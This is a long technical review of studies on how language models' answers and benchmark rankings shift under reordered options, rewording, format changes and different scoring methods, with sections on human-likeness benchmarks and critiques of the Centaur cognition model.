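Reordering the options still changes the answers of more recent models. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested instruction-tuned Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on six datasets. Three contain factual questions with one correct answer. The other three, the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey, contain questions about opinions or values.

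The researchers made seven kinds of change to each prompt, such as typos, new answer labels and shuffled options. They set the temperature to zero to limit run-to-run variation. For each question i and kind of change, the consistency score is the share of prompt variants that produce the most common answer:

Cᵢ = maxᵧ nᵢ(y) / Nᵢ,

where nᵢ(y) is the number of variants with answer y and Nᵢ is the number of variants with a valid answer. A model that answers "agree" to five of eight variants and "disagree" to three scores 0.625. The table gives averages over the four families.

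| Change to the prompt | Belief questions | Factual questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled options | 0.328 | 0.485 | 0.157 |
| Layout and format | 0.743 | 0.873 | 0.130 |
| New answer labels | 0.771 | 0.827 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrase | 0.888 | 0.938 | 0.050 |
| Spelling errors | 0.917 | 0.938 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.928 | 0.943 | 0.015 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.933 | 0.938 | 0.005 |

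Reordering the options cut average consistency to 0.407, far below the next lowest figure of 0.799, for new answer labels. Belief questions were less stable than factual ones under every kind of change, though the gap was tiny for near-synonyms. Option order and format together account for about two-thirds of the overall gap. Kamal and colleagues suggest that a factual question has a fixed answer that constrains the model, while for opinion questions the model may use labels or positions as cues for how to respond.

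A score of 0.328 is close to what a model would get by ignoring the content of the options. If a tester rotates four options through all four positions, a model that always picks whichever option is listed first gives four different answers and scores 0.25.

However, the option-order figures may overstate the problem. When Kamal and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers or symbols, they converted each reply back to the original option before comparing answers. For shuffled options, they mention only tracking the correct answer, which belief questions don't have. If they compared letters, a model that kept choosing "agree" would appear to change its answer whenever "agree" moved to a new letter.

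The published statistics also appear to contain an error, since the test results for each dataset as a whole are identical to those for Gemma alone. The paper names model families but not exact versions, so other researchers can't easily check the figures.

### People change their answers too

A model answering a factual question should ideally be 100% consistent, but one simulating a respondent should be only as consistent as real people are. Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) built eleven tests on this principle in *Artificial Societies Benchmark* and ran them on nine models, using data from 20 human sources. All four researchers work for a company called Artificial Societies.

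In one personality survey, people answered three items twice in identical wording and gave the same answer about 73% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B repeated its answer 54% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 93% and Gemma 4 31B 99%. An ordinary consistency test would rank Gemma first and Qwen last of the three. Ranking them by closeness to people reverses the order, since Qwen is 19 points from the human figure, Scout 20 and Gemma 26. Seven of the nine models repeated their answers more often than people did.

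A model can match the human rate without changing its answers for the reasons people do. Most of the models ran at a temperature of 1, so some of their changes came from random sampling. A tester might bring a model's repeat rate to 73% by adjusting the temperature, without making the model imitate people any better.

Other results from the same survey suggest that Qwen's changes were not very humanlike. Some pairs of items describe opposite traits, and people endorsed both or rejected both about 8% of the time. Scout did so 21% of the time and Qwen 24%, the highest rate of the nine. On another personality dataset, SAPA, Qwen's answer frequencies were the closest to people's, with an average TVD of 0.38. A leaderboard based on answer frequencies would rank Qwen first on SAPA, even though it contradicted itself about three times as often as people did in the first survey.

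Models were also more consistent than people when a question was reworded. People gave the same answer to both phrasings about 85% of the time, Scout 90%, and the other eight models 100%. Another task measured belief in a claim if 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99% of scientists agreed on it. About 48% of people lowered their belief at least once as the agreement rose, but no model did. Models that avoid this kind of error give more sensible answers but imitate people less accurately.

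Chidichimo and colleagues also compared how option order affected models and people. In a 2024 US election survey, respondents rated how much attention they pay to politics. Reversing the options lowered the share who chose one answer by 4.4 percentage points. The table shows the change for four models and how far each was from the human change.

| Model | Change after reversal (points) | Difference from people (points) |
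|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.3 | 4.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +0.5 | 4.9 |
| Mistral Small | −10.6 | 6.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranks first for human-like answers, but Scout would rank first if the test rewarded stable ones. Mistral Small is last on both measures, although it is the only one of the four models that shows a sizeable effect in the same direction as in humans. These figures come from one run of each model on one question, so the small differences between the other three may not be reliable.

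The benchmark also includes two control programs that contain no language model. One draws each simulated answer at random from the human frequencies for that question, independently of the simulated person's other answers. On SAPA, it reproduced the frequencies closely, but its correlations between personality traits were off by 0.17 on average. The other control also approximates the links between answers, and its average error was 0.04. A leaderboard that scored only answer frequencies would give both controls nearly full marks, despite the first one's larger errors in the correlations. Neither would be a fair entry, because both start from the human answers.

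Another test changed the messenger to whom a political argument was attributed, which should affect how people rate it. Changing the messenger moved people's ratings by an average of 0.52 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The models' average error in predicting this effect ranged from 0.23 points for Grok 4.3 to 1.10 for Claude Opus 5, and for several models it was as large as the effect.

### Centaur and the prediction of single choices

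Centaur is a language model built to predict what individual people will do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They made it by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on text records of 160 experiments, covering more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Each record contains the instructions, then what the participant saw and chose on each trial.

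The researchers held out 10% of the participants for testing. Centaur reads a test participant's session up to a given trial and assigns a probability p to each possible choice. Its error on that trial is the negative log-likelihood, −log p, of the choice the participant made. Lower is better, and assigning equal probability to two options gives 0.69.

Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama model and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. These averages mean that the models typically assigned probabilities of 0.64, 0.56 and 0.57, respectively, to the choices people made. Centaur beat the task-specific models in all but one experiment.

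Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on modified experiments. Its training data included the two-step task, in which participants learn which of two early choices tends to lead to rewards later, with a story about spaceships looking for treasure. In a version about magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51, a specialised model 0.61 and Llama 0.63. In a gambling task with three options, a number absent from the training data, Centaur scored 0.42, a specialised model 0.98 and Llama 0.62. On logical reasoning, which the training data left out, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92.

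Centaur did less well on the wider range of questions in SimBench. Hu and colleagues scored it at 8.54 and the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B at 16.56. Centaur was better at preserving disagreement between people, while the ordinary version did better where people mostly agreed.

### Removing and contradicting the instructions

In every one of Binz and colleagues' tests, the instructions matched the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed that. They took the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best and altered its input in three ways:

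- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial.
- They removed everything except the participant's earlier choices, leaving a string of letters such as J and I.
- They replaced the instructions with a command to output "J" every time, whatever the rest of the text contained.

Centaur beat the specialised models on all four tasks, both when the instructions were missing and when they misleadingly told it to output "J" every time. It also beat the original Llama on two of the four in both conditions. With only the string of earlier choices, it beat the specialised models on two tasks. The researchers had expected a model that understood the tasks to perform at around chance level without the instructions, and worse than the specialised models. Such a model should also have stopped predicting people's choices when told to output "J" every time.

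Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues in the data. The three conditions support this to different degrees. Removing the instructions provides little evidence for it, because the trials still describe the task. In one task, participants decide which trees to plant, and the text of each trial gives the type of tree, the choice, the points earned and the points the other choice would have earned. A person could work out the goal from a few trials.

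The test with misleading instructions provides stronger evidence. A person told to press J every time would presumably do so, and a model that followed the instruction would give every other choice a very low probability. The result shows that Centaur largely disregards an instruction when it conflicts with the choices that follow. This is a serious fault in a model meant to simulate any experiment a researcher can describe in words, though it is unsurprising, since the training records paired people's choices with the instructions they had received.

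Predicting from a person's earlier choices is the clearest example of how a model can score well without using information about the task. People often repeat or alternate their choices, so the earlier ones help predict the later ones. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, attribute much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models to such patterns.

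Even so, Centaur used its instructions to some extent. On all four tasks, it predicted people significantly better with the original text than in any of the three altered conditions. Liu and Ding suggest that the original text may simply have resembled the training data more closely. They present their results as a reason to test such models with unusual inputs, and do not reject the general approach.

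When Live Science asked Centaur's developers about these findings, it received no response by the time of publication.

### Predicting a choice and producing one

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, kept the instructions the same but changed where the earlier choices came from. In the standard test, Centaur predicts a real participant's next choice from what that participant has done so far. They also ran Centaur freely, so that each new choice was based on its own earlier ones.

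A program can predict a person's next choice accurately and still behave very differently from that person when it makes its own choices. Suppose a person picks one option 55 times in a row, notices that it has stopped paying, and picks the other 45 times. A program that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice is right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the same program made all the choices itself, repeating its own last choice each time, it would never switch.

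Namazova and colleagues used a 100-trial task in which one option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the rates swapped after trial 50. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama, but when the models made their own choices, Llama's switch to the better option looked more like the one in the reference data. In some runs Centaur never switched. The reference data for this task came from a simple learning program, not from people, although people do switch within several trials of such a swap.

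The horizon task gives participants either one or six free choices between two options. People explore more when they have six, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model in a test with only six participants, but it did not show this effect when it ran freely. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur was worse than a specialised model at both prediction and free-running behaviour, and it made many more errors than people do.

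These findings seem to conflict with the original paper, in which Binz and colleagues ran Centaur freely on the horizon task and found it similar to people. Centaur earned 54.12 points on average, against 52.78 for the human participants, and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. But Binz and colleagues compared total rewards and a summary measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues compared how often Centaur and people chose the better option at each point in the task. A model can earn a similar total to people while making different choices during the task.

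Namazova and colleagues also point out that psychologists usually fit a specialised model to one participant and test it on that person's remaining trials. In the original comparison, Binz and colleagues tested these models on entirely new participants, which puts the models at a disadvantage. Some of Centaur's lead may come from this choice.

### Does good prediction explain anything?

Binz and colleagues describe Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Critics object that a model can predict behaviour without working like the mind that produced it. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues argue that the developers never severely tested Centaur on the effects that matter most to psychological theory. They report that it behaves in wildly implausible ways when the experiments are changed slightly or the instructions are absurd. They also argue that a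 model that passed such tests would not necessarily explain anything.

According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers's team found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur predicts human response times better than the specialised models. They based these predictions on Centaur's uncertainty about each choice, not on how long Centaur itself took to respond, so both findings could be correct.

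In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) compare inferring a shared mechanism from matching behaviour to treating an aeroplane as an explanation of how birds fly. They gave five general-purpose language models a description of the two-step task, without training them on human choices. The models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. If general-purpose models can match Centaur's fit, the fit alone is poor evidence that Centaur has learned how people think.

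Their method of measuring fit relies on poor estimates of the models' probabilities. They could not read the probabilities directly, so they requested each of 300 choices 150 times at a temperature of zero and counted how often the answer matched the person's. At that setting, a model should nearly always give its most likely answer, and any variation comes mainly from irregularities in the software.

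*Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critique of Centaur, proposes dropping the theoretical claims and using the model as a practical tool for predicting behaviour in areas such as medicine and disaster response. Free-running behaviour would still matter for some of these uses, because a planner simulating an evacuation, for example, has no record of people's earlier choices to give the model.

Centaur's defenders reply that prediction can lead to explanation. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes how Binz and colleagues have used Centaur as a target for simpler models. They revise an interpretable model until it predicts behaviour in a task almost as well as Centaur does, then use the revised model as the explanation. This can work even if Centaur doesn't resemble the mind, but the patterns Centaur has picked up must be worth explaining, and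 a tendency to repeat the last choice may not be what a researcher was looking for.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) tests the idea more directly. AI agents developed theories of how people choose between pairs of options, using experiments that each had 25 participants simulated by Centaur. The paper then compares the theories with real people's choices in ten experiments that were not used to develop them, and reports that theories built on simulated data can generalise to people. This is better evidence of Centaur's usefulness than its fit to past choices, because a theory based only on Centaur's quirks should fail on new human data. The study covers one type of decision, and the simulated participants received text in the same format as Centaur's training data, so it does not address the failures that Liu and Ding found with unfamiliar instructions.

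## Question-answering leaderboards after rewording and reordering

A factual question has one correct answer, so a model gains nothing by changing its answer as often as people do. Many leaderboards test factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions and rank models by the share they get right. Researchers have edited these questions in many ways and compared the rankings before and after. The changes in ranking range from large reversals to almost none, depending on the edit, the scoring method and how far apart the models' original scores were.

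### Moving the options in MMLU

In an early demonstration, *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) tested 11 open models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects. They changed the order of the options, the symbols that label them and the method of determining a model's choice, and reported that models moved by up to eight places in the ranking.

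In one test, they put the correct answer in the same position on every question. The table gives the accuracy of three of the models, in per cent, and Kendall's tau between the original and new rankings of all 11 models.

| Position of the correct answer | Llama2-7b | Llama2-13b-chat | Yi-34b | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original positions | 41.8 | 53.1 | 73.4 | – |
| Always A | 66.4 | 36.7 | 66.2 | 0.455 |
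| Always B | 30.4 | 56.7 | 75.2 | 0.527 |
| Always C | 36.3 | 71.8 | 78.1 | 0.527 |
| Always D | 23.4 | 42.6 | 73.9 | 0.855 |

Llama2-7b picks option A so often that it rises ten places, from last to first, when A is always correct. Making A correct every time exposes a bias well, but no leaderboard would do it, because a program that always answered A would score 100%.

Randomly shuffling the answer options is closer to what a benchmark's designers might do. Alzahrani and colleagues tried this on about 300 questions across three subjects, after rewriting options that referred to others, such as "all of the above". Yi-6b fell from third to ninth and Llama2-13b-chat rose from ninth to fifth, while the top two models kept their places. Kendall's tau between the original and shuffled rankings was 0.564, meaning that 12 of the 55 pairs of models switched order.

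Chance may explain part of this. Ten of the 11 models scored between 29 and 42% on the original version of these questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Scores from random guessing on 300 questions would have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and each shuffle changes which questions a model that picks by letter gets right by luck.

Some edits hardly changed the rankings. Tau stayed above 0.9 when the researchers removed the subject's name from the instructions or ended the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:".

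The scoring method also changed the ranking. The usual method on MMLU compares the probabilities a model gives to the letters A to D. Cloze scoring shows the model one answer at a time and compares the probabilities of the answer texts. This nearly eliminates the bias towards answers in certain positions, but models tend to score lower. Alzahrani and colleagues recommend a hybrid, which shows all the options together and then compares the probabilities of their texts, though they acknowledge that its rankings can still change.

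### One edit, six models

*Brittlebench* tests newer models and more kinds of edit. The researchers ranked six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on each benchmark, applied one edit, such as adding typos or quotation marks, and ranked them again. The order changed in 63% of cases.

A single swap between neighbouring models counts as a change in ranking, so the rank correlations are more informative. Padding the prompt with quotation marks or line breaks gave the lowest average Spearman correlations, 0.63 to 0.67. With six models, a value of 0.66 could mean one model moved three places. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave 0.87 to 0.91, close to the 0.89 that two separate swaps between neighbours would give. Rankings were more stable when the prompt included a few solved examples, with correlations of 0.73 for padding and 0.95 to 0.96 for the mildest edits.

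The size of the drop in accuracy does not explain this pattern. The most harmful word-level edit, such as typos or split words, lowered the six models' accuracy by similar amounts, between 7.1 and 9.4 points on average. The most harmful padding lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for the largest Qwen model and 21.6 points for the smallest Llama model, and such uneven losses can easily change the models' ranking. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by no more than 1.2 points for any of the six.

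Questions damaged by the edits probably explain little of this. An AI judge checked 100 examples of each edit on each benchmark, and three experts checked some of the edits most likely to change the meaning. Overall, 99.8% of the judged examples kept all the information needed to answer.

*Brittlebench* also splits the variation in a model's results into two parts. One part comes from questions that the model consistently gets right or wrong, and the other from questions on which its success depends on the wording. Let pᵢ be the share of versions of question i that the model answers correctly, and p̄ the average of pᵢ over all questions. Then

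total variance = p̄(1 − p̄)

prompt variance = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

brittleness = prompt variance / total variance.

Suppose a model answers four questions in four versions each. It gets every version of the first right, every version of the second wrong, and half the versions of each of the other two right. Half its answers are correct overall, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The prompt variance is 0 for each of the first two questions and 0.25 for each of the other two, which averages to 0.125. This is half the total variance, so brittleness is 50%.

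Brittleness was roughly 50% for most of the open models and lower, but still above 25%, for the two commercial models in the study. The prompt accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On four other multiple-choice benchmarks, most of the variance came from the questions.

Very different models can have a brittleness of about 50%. In the example, half of the questions change between right and wrong. Now suppose a model always answers 96 out of 100 questions correctly and gets the other four right half the time. Its total variance is 0.0196 and its prompt variance is 0.01, so its brittleness is 51%, although only 4% of the questions ever change. The score also doesn't measure whether two models would swap places.

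The researchers ran each version only once, so they could not separate the effect of an edit from run-to-run variation. They therefore call the prompt's share an upper bound for models whose answers vary between runs.

### Changed words and changed syntax

Kostić and colleagues tested two kinds of rewording separately on their 23 models. A language model either replaced words with synonyms or kept the words and changed the grammar, for instance from active to passive. They used the benchmarks MMLU, SQuAD and AMEGA. In SQuAD, models find answers in Wikipedia passages. AMEGA requires free-form answers about medical cases, which are scored out of 50 against clinical guidelines.

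The table shows the average drop in points and Kendall's tau between the original and edited rankings. The drops for SQuAD are in F1, a word-overlap score.

| Benchmark | Drop, new words | Drop, new syntax | Tau, new words | Tau, new syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Rewording lowered MMLU scores the most but barely changed the ranking. The original scores ranged from 13.3% to 86.1%, and 19 of the 23 models lost between 7.0 and 10.2 points. Only two pairs of models clearly swapped places, and they had started 0.7 and 0.8 points apart.

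On SQuAD, GPT-4.1-Nano fell from eighth to twelfth after the word changes. The published ranks appear to come from semantic answer similarity, a metric that gives partial credit for paraphrased answers. Before the changes, five models, including GPT-4.1-Nano, scored between 93.7 and 94.1. GPT-4.1-Nano then lost 2.1 points and the other four lost 1.5 to 1.7, so it fell four places by losing about half a point more than they did.

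Bad synonyms, like the one in the item about Maslow's hierarchy of needs, may have caused some of the drop on MMLU. A spoiled question lowers a model's score only if the model would have answered the original correctly, so stronger models can lose more points. This could help explain why larger models lost more on MMLU (the correlation between size and drop was 0.84) but tended to lose less on SQuAD and AMEGA. It also means a large drop with a stable ranking is weak evidence that the models misunderstood the new wording.

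### Forty-eight ways to label the options

Larger reversals occur when the format interferes with how a model reads the option labels. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven models on five sets of multiple-choice questions about images. They used 48 formats, combining four kinds of label (such as A or 1), four ways of punctuating it (such as "A." or "(A)") and three ways of separating the options. In every format they rotated the options through the positions, so that a preference for one position could not explain the differences.

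On A-OKVQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, one format change moved the model LLaVA-OV from second-lowest to first, with a difference in accuracy of nearly 50 points. The ranking also varied widely on MME-RealWorld-Lite. On MMBench and V\*Bench, the leader stayed the same while lower places changed. HRBench-4K had the most stable ranking of the five.

Rosenthal and colleagues trace much of the effect to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Some models' tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the letter A never appears in the prompt as a separate token, even though the model has to produce it as its answer. In formats where this happened, average accuracy was 43.4 points lower for LLaVA-1.5, 30.6 lower for LLaVA-OV and 18.3 lower for Qwen2-VL. Two other models did slightly better in these formats. Gemma-3, whose tokenizer always kept the label separate, varied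 least across all formats.

A further test suggests that the largest reversals come from a few combinations of model and format. The researchers found each model's best format on HRBench-4K and used it on the other four datasets in place of their standard formats. On A-OKVQA, LLaVA-1.5 gained 65.2 points, LLaVA-OV 48.2 and Qwen2-VL 41.0, while the other four models changed by no more than 2.4. On the remaining three datasets, no model changed by more than 2.8 points. Three models had therefore scored far below their ability under the standard A-OKVQA format, and a leaderboard could correct most of that error by choosing another format.

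### Paraphrases that lower scores but keep the order

The largest of these studies found stable rankings. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. They used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions, and left the wording and order of the answer options unchanged.

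When asked six versions of each question (the original and five paraphrases), models on average gave more than one answer to 15 to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Accuracy also fell for most models. The researchers drew 1,000 random samples per benchmark, each using one version of every question. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did worse on these samples than on the original wording, five did about the same and one did better.

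However, the ranking hardly changed. On all six benchmarks, Kendall's tau between the rankings by original accuracy and by median accuracy over the samples was above 0.9. Lunardi and colleagues conclude that benchmarks can be used to compare models reasonably well, even though they overestimate how accurately the models would answer differently worded questions.

A high tau was easier to reach because the models varied widely, with average accuracy running from 24% to 87%. The six weakest models scored almost identically on every benchmark, close to chance, as they would if they all chose the same option number every time. Of the 561 pairs of models, 168 pair one of these six with a stronger model, and a paraphrase is unlikely to reverse the order of most of those pairs.

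A tau of 0.9 also allows up to 28 reversed pairs, and the top five models were only four points apart. Taking the median over many samples reduces the effect of any single set of wordings, so rankings might change more on a leaderboard that replaced each question with one paraphrase. Still, the result is good evidence that paraphrasing affects most models in a similar way.

Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, those that more often gave the same answer across paraphrases also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.79). Among smaller models, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (−0.51), partly because some of the weakest kept giving the same wrong answer.

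Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, also found that scores fell but the ranking held, in a much smaller test. Qwen2.5 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters, lost 6 to 10 points on paraphrased school science questions, but Qwen2.5 stayed ahead on both the easy and the hard set. Manual inspection showed that some paraphrases had added or left out information, so the models' sensitivity to wording may account for only part of the drop.

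### When the scoring misreads an answer

Some apparent changes in a model's answers are scoring errors. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that these errors cause much of the instability in earlier studies. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates. One template asked the model to reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", while others labelled the options with numbers instead of letters.

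The conventional scoring method compares the probabilities of the option labels. If a template leads the model to begin its reply with "I have chosen", the label probabilities at that point may be a poor guide to which option it would name. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under this method ranged from 25%, the level expected from guessing, to 90%.

Hua and colleagues then let the models write out their replies and gave each reply to an AI judge, together with the question and the correct answer. The judge decided whether the reply matched. For Gemma-2, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, which is too wide for that standard deviation and may be a misprint for 0.017.)

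The rankings became steadier too. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between rankings under different templates. The conventional method requires access to probabilities, so the researchers could apply it only to the four open models.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring, four open models | AI judge, same four models | AI judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
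| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The middle column is the fair comparison, because the last one adds three commercial models. These scored 94 to 96% on ARC-Challenge and the open models 83 to 90%, so changing the template was unlikely to make an open model outrank a commercial one. Even so, the improvement is large on all three benchmarks.

The scorer needs to recognise a correct answer however the model writes it, but it doesn't always have to be an AI judge. For mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues also used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and the rankings were as stable with the program as with the judge, with a correlation of 0.96 in each case.

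Some instability remained even with better scoring. Among the four open models, the correlation on GPQA was 0.50, so their order still changed considerably between templates. The researchers also had people grade replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Gemma-2 was either right under every template or wrong under every template for 86% of ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52% of GPQA questions. Because people graded these replies, misread answers can't explain why its correctness varied between templates on the other 48% of GPQA questions.

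The judge can also make rankings unstable. Hua and colleagues found that replacing Gemini with a GPT model as the judge barely changed the results on ARC-Challenge. But *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the judge's instructions in five ways and compared the resulting rankings of four models. On SQuAD v2, where the judge only had to decide whether an answer was correct, the average tau was 0.18. The test used 100 samples per task, so small differences between the models may have contributed to the low tau.

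### When reordering changes the chosen answer

The 12 templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* all listed the options in their original order. Reordering the options can make a model choose a different answer, and the scoring method does not cause that change.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives the example of a question that asks which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. Phi-3-mini answers A when A is heat, and still answers A when the researchers rotate the options so that A is electrical, solar or light. It is right once and wrong three times, and a judge that understood every reply perfectly would give the same marks.

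Reordering the options can change a model's answer even without a preference for one letter. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) used questions with 20 options, of which only three were serious candidates. Shuffling all 20 changed 17.8% of the answers given by Qwen3-8B and 11.0% of those given by Gemma 4 12B. Shuffling only the other 17, so that the three candidates kept their positions and letters, still changed 15.3% of Qwen's answers and 6.0% of Gemma's. The order of options that a model has practically ruled out can therefore affect its choice among the rest.

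Option order matters less for stronger models, according to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026). On 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, shuffling the options changed the results on 0.5 to 6.2% of items for leading models and 25 to 30% for small ones. None of the models showed a systematic position bias. For the small models, gains and losses nearly balanced, which the researchers interpret as random variation. That interpretation needs further testing, because a model sensitive to option order could also gain on some questions and lose on others.

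### Separating order from run-to-run variation

In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) tested JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option in a single step instead of writing a reply. They ran the test in September 2026 with questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone cause harm. Each question had four options, which they rotated so that every option appeared once in every position. They matched each answer to the option's text before comparing results.

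JEV can give different answers to the same prompt, and every rotation is also a new request. The researchers therefore sent each question four more times unchanged. The table shows the share of questions on which JEV gave more than one answer.

| Questions | Four rotations | Four identical requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (1,987) | 37.4% | 9.2% | 28.2 points |
| Biology (1,273) | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.2 points |

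Run-to-run variation accounts for about a quarter of the instability in both sets, and option order for most of the rest.

Across the four rotations, accuracy varied by only 0.8 points on the cybersecurity questions and 1.3 on the biology questions, because correct answers lost in one order were replaced by others. Option order could therefore have had a real effect in the law school test, even though the gains and losses balanced.

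Averaging JEV's probabilities over the four rotations raised its cybersecurity accuracy by 3.8 points. Averaging over four identical requests raised it by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Both methods used the same number of requests, so the gain came from varying the order.

The audit covers one unusual model, so it produces no ranking. The equivalent control for a leaderboard is to rank all the models several times on identical prompts and compute tau between those rankings. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) did something similar with embedding models, repeating each edit three times. The rankings from the repeated runs were closer to one another than to the original ranking, so random variation between runs was not the main reason the order changed.

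### Why close neighbours swap

In the original MMLU results of Alzahrani and colleagues, Yi-6b ranked third with 61.12% and Llama2-70b-chat fourth with 61.11%, a difference of one or two questions out of 14,042. Almost any edit could reverse the order of two models this close without revealing much about either.

Suppose an edit shifts each model's score independently, and the shifts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two models' shifts then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so two models half a point apart swap places 36% of the time, and two models three points apart less than 2% of the time. A table of six models has five neighbouring pairs, so at least one swap is likely if the gaps are small. This helps explain how a single edit could change the order in 63% of cases in *Brittlebench*.

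*MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector tasks, shows the same effect with 15 models and three prompts. The typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, which is 14% of the gap between the best and worst models (0.242). If the 15 models were spread evenly over that gap, they would be 0.017 apart, so a shift of 0.034 could move a model past two others. The average tau between prompts was 0.683. Models often changed places in the middle of the ranking, but the top and bottom groups stayed separate.

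The image-question study by Rosenthal and colleagues includes pairs of models that differ mainly in size. On V\*Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-32B averaged 80.5% and the 7B version 77.4%, but the smaller model scored higher in seven of the 48 formats. Gemma-3-27B averaged 45.1% and the 4B version 34.4%, and the larger model scored higher in all 48 formats, even though its accuracy varied by almost 6 points between them.

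A leaderboard can measure small gaps more precisely by comparing models question by question, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends. If two models each answer about 80% of 1,000 questions correctly and their results are unrelated, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points. But models with similar scores tend to get the same questions right. If exactly one of the two is right on only 10% of the questions, the standard error falls to about 1 point. Readers can make this comparison only if the leaderboard publishes each model's result on every question.

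## Measuring the consistency of free-form answers

Checking whether a model gives the same answer twice is easy when the answer is a letter or a name. When answers are whole sentences, many testers decide whether two of them agree by using the same similarity metrics that leaderboards use to score outputs. These metrics match people's ratings fairly well overall, but they can give a high score to two answers that contradict each other. Some testers instead use AI judges or reward models (models trained to score answers). These models' verdicts can change with the wording or order of the answers, and sometimes even when the input is the same.

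### From identical answers to equivalent ones

The agreement formula of Elazar and colleagues counts the pairs of answers that are identical. Raj and colleagues kept the formula but replaced the check for identity with a function f that scores how well two answers agree:

consistency = Σ f(yᵢ, yⱼ) / (n(n − 1)),

where y₁ to yₙ are the answers to n wordings of a question. The sum covers each pair in both directions, because some choices of f depend on direction. "She lives in Paris" implies "She lives in France", for example, but not the reverse.

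Suppose a tester asks in three wordings when a museum closes, and the model answers "It closes at five", "The doors shut at 5 p.m." and "It closes at six". No two answers are identical, so the original formula gives 0. If f is 1 for two answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, one of the three pairs agrees and the consistency is 1/3.

Raj and colleagues tried several versions of f on answers to reworded questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Three volunteers labelled 903 pairs of answers as consistent or inconsistent. An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, came closest to their labels, with a Spearman correlation of 0.70. BERTScore reached 0.54, a paraphrase detector 0.52 and word overlap 0.32.

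The choice of f also affected how the models ranked for consistency. GPT-3 came first of five models on every measure, but OPT-2.7B, a smaller open model, came second by entailment and last by word overlap. BERTScore barely separated the five, with scores from 88.8 to 92.3 out of 100, while the entailment scores ranged from 18.0 to 42.5.

### How one "not" can escape a metric

"The medicine is safe to take with alcohol" and "The medicine is not safe to take with alcohol" contradict each other, but their ROUGE-L score is about 0.94 when averaged over both directions, because all eight words of the first appear in the second in the same order. "Drinking while on this drug does no harm" agrees with the first sentence but scores 0 against it because the two share no words.

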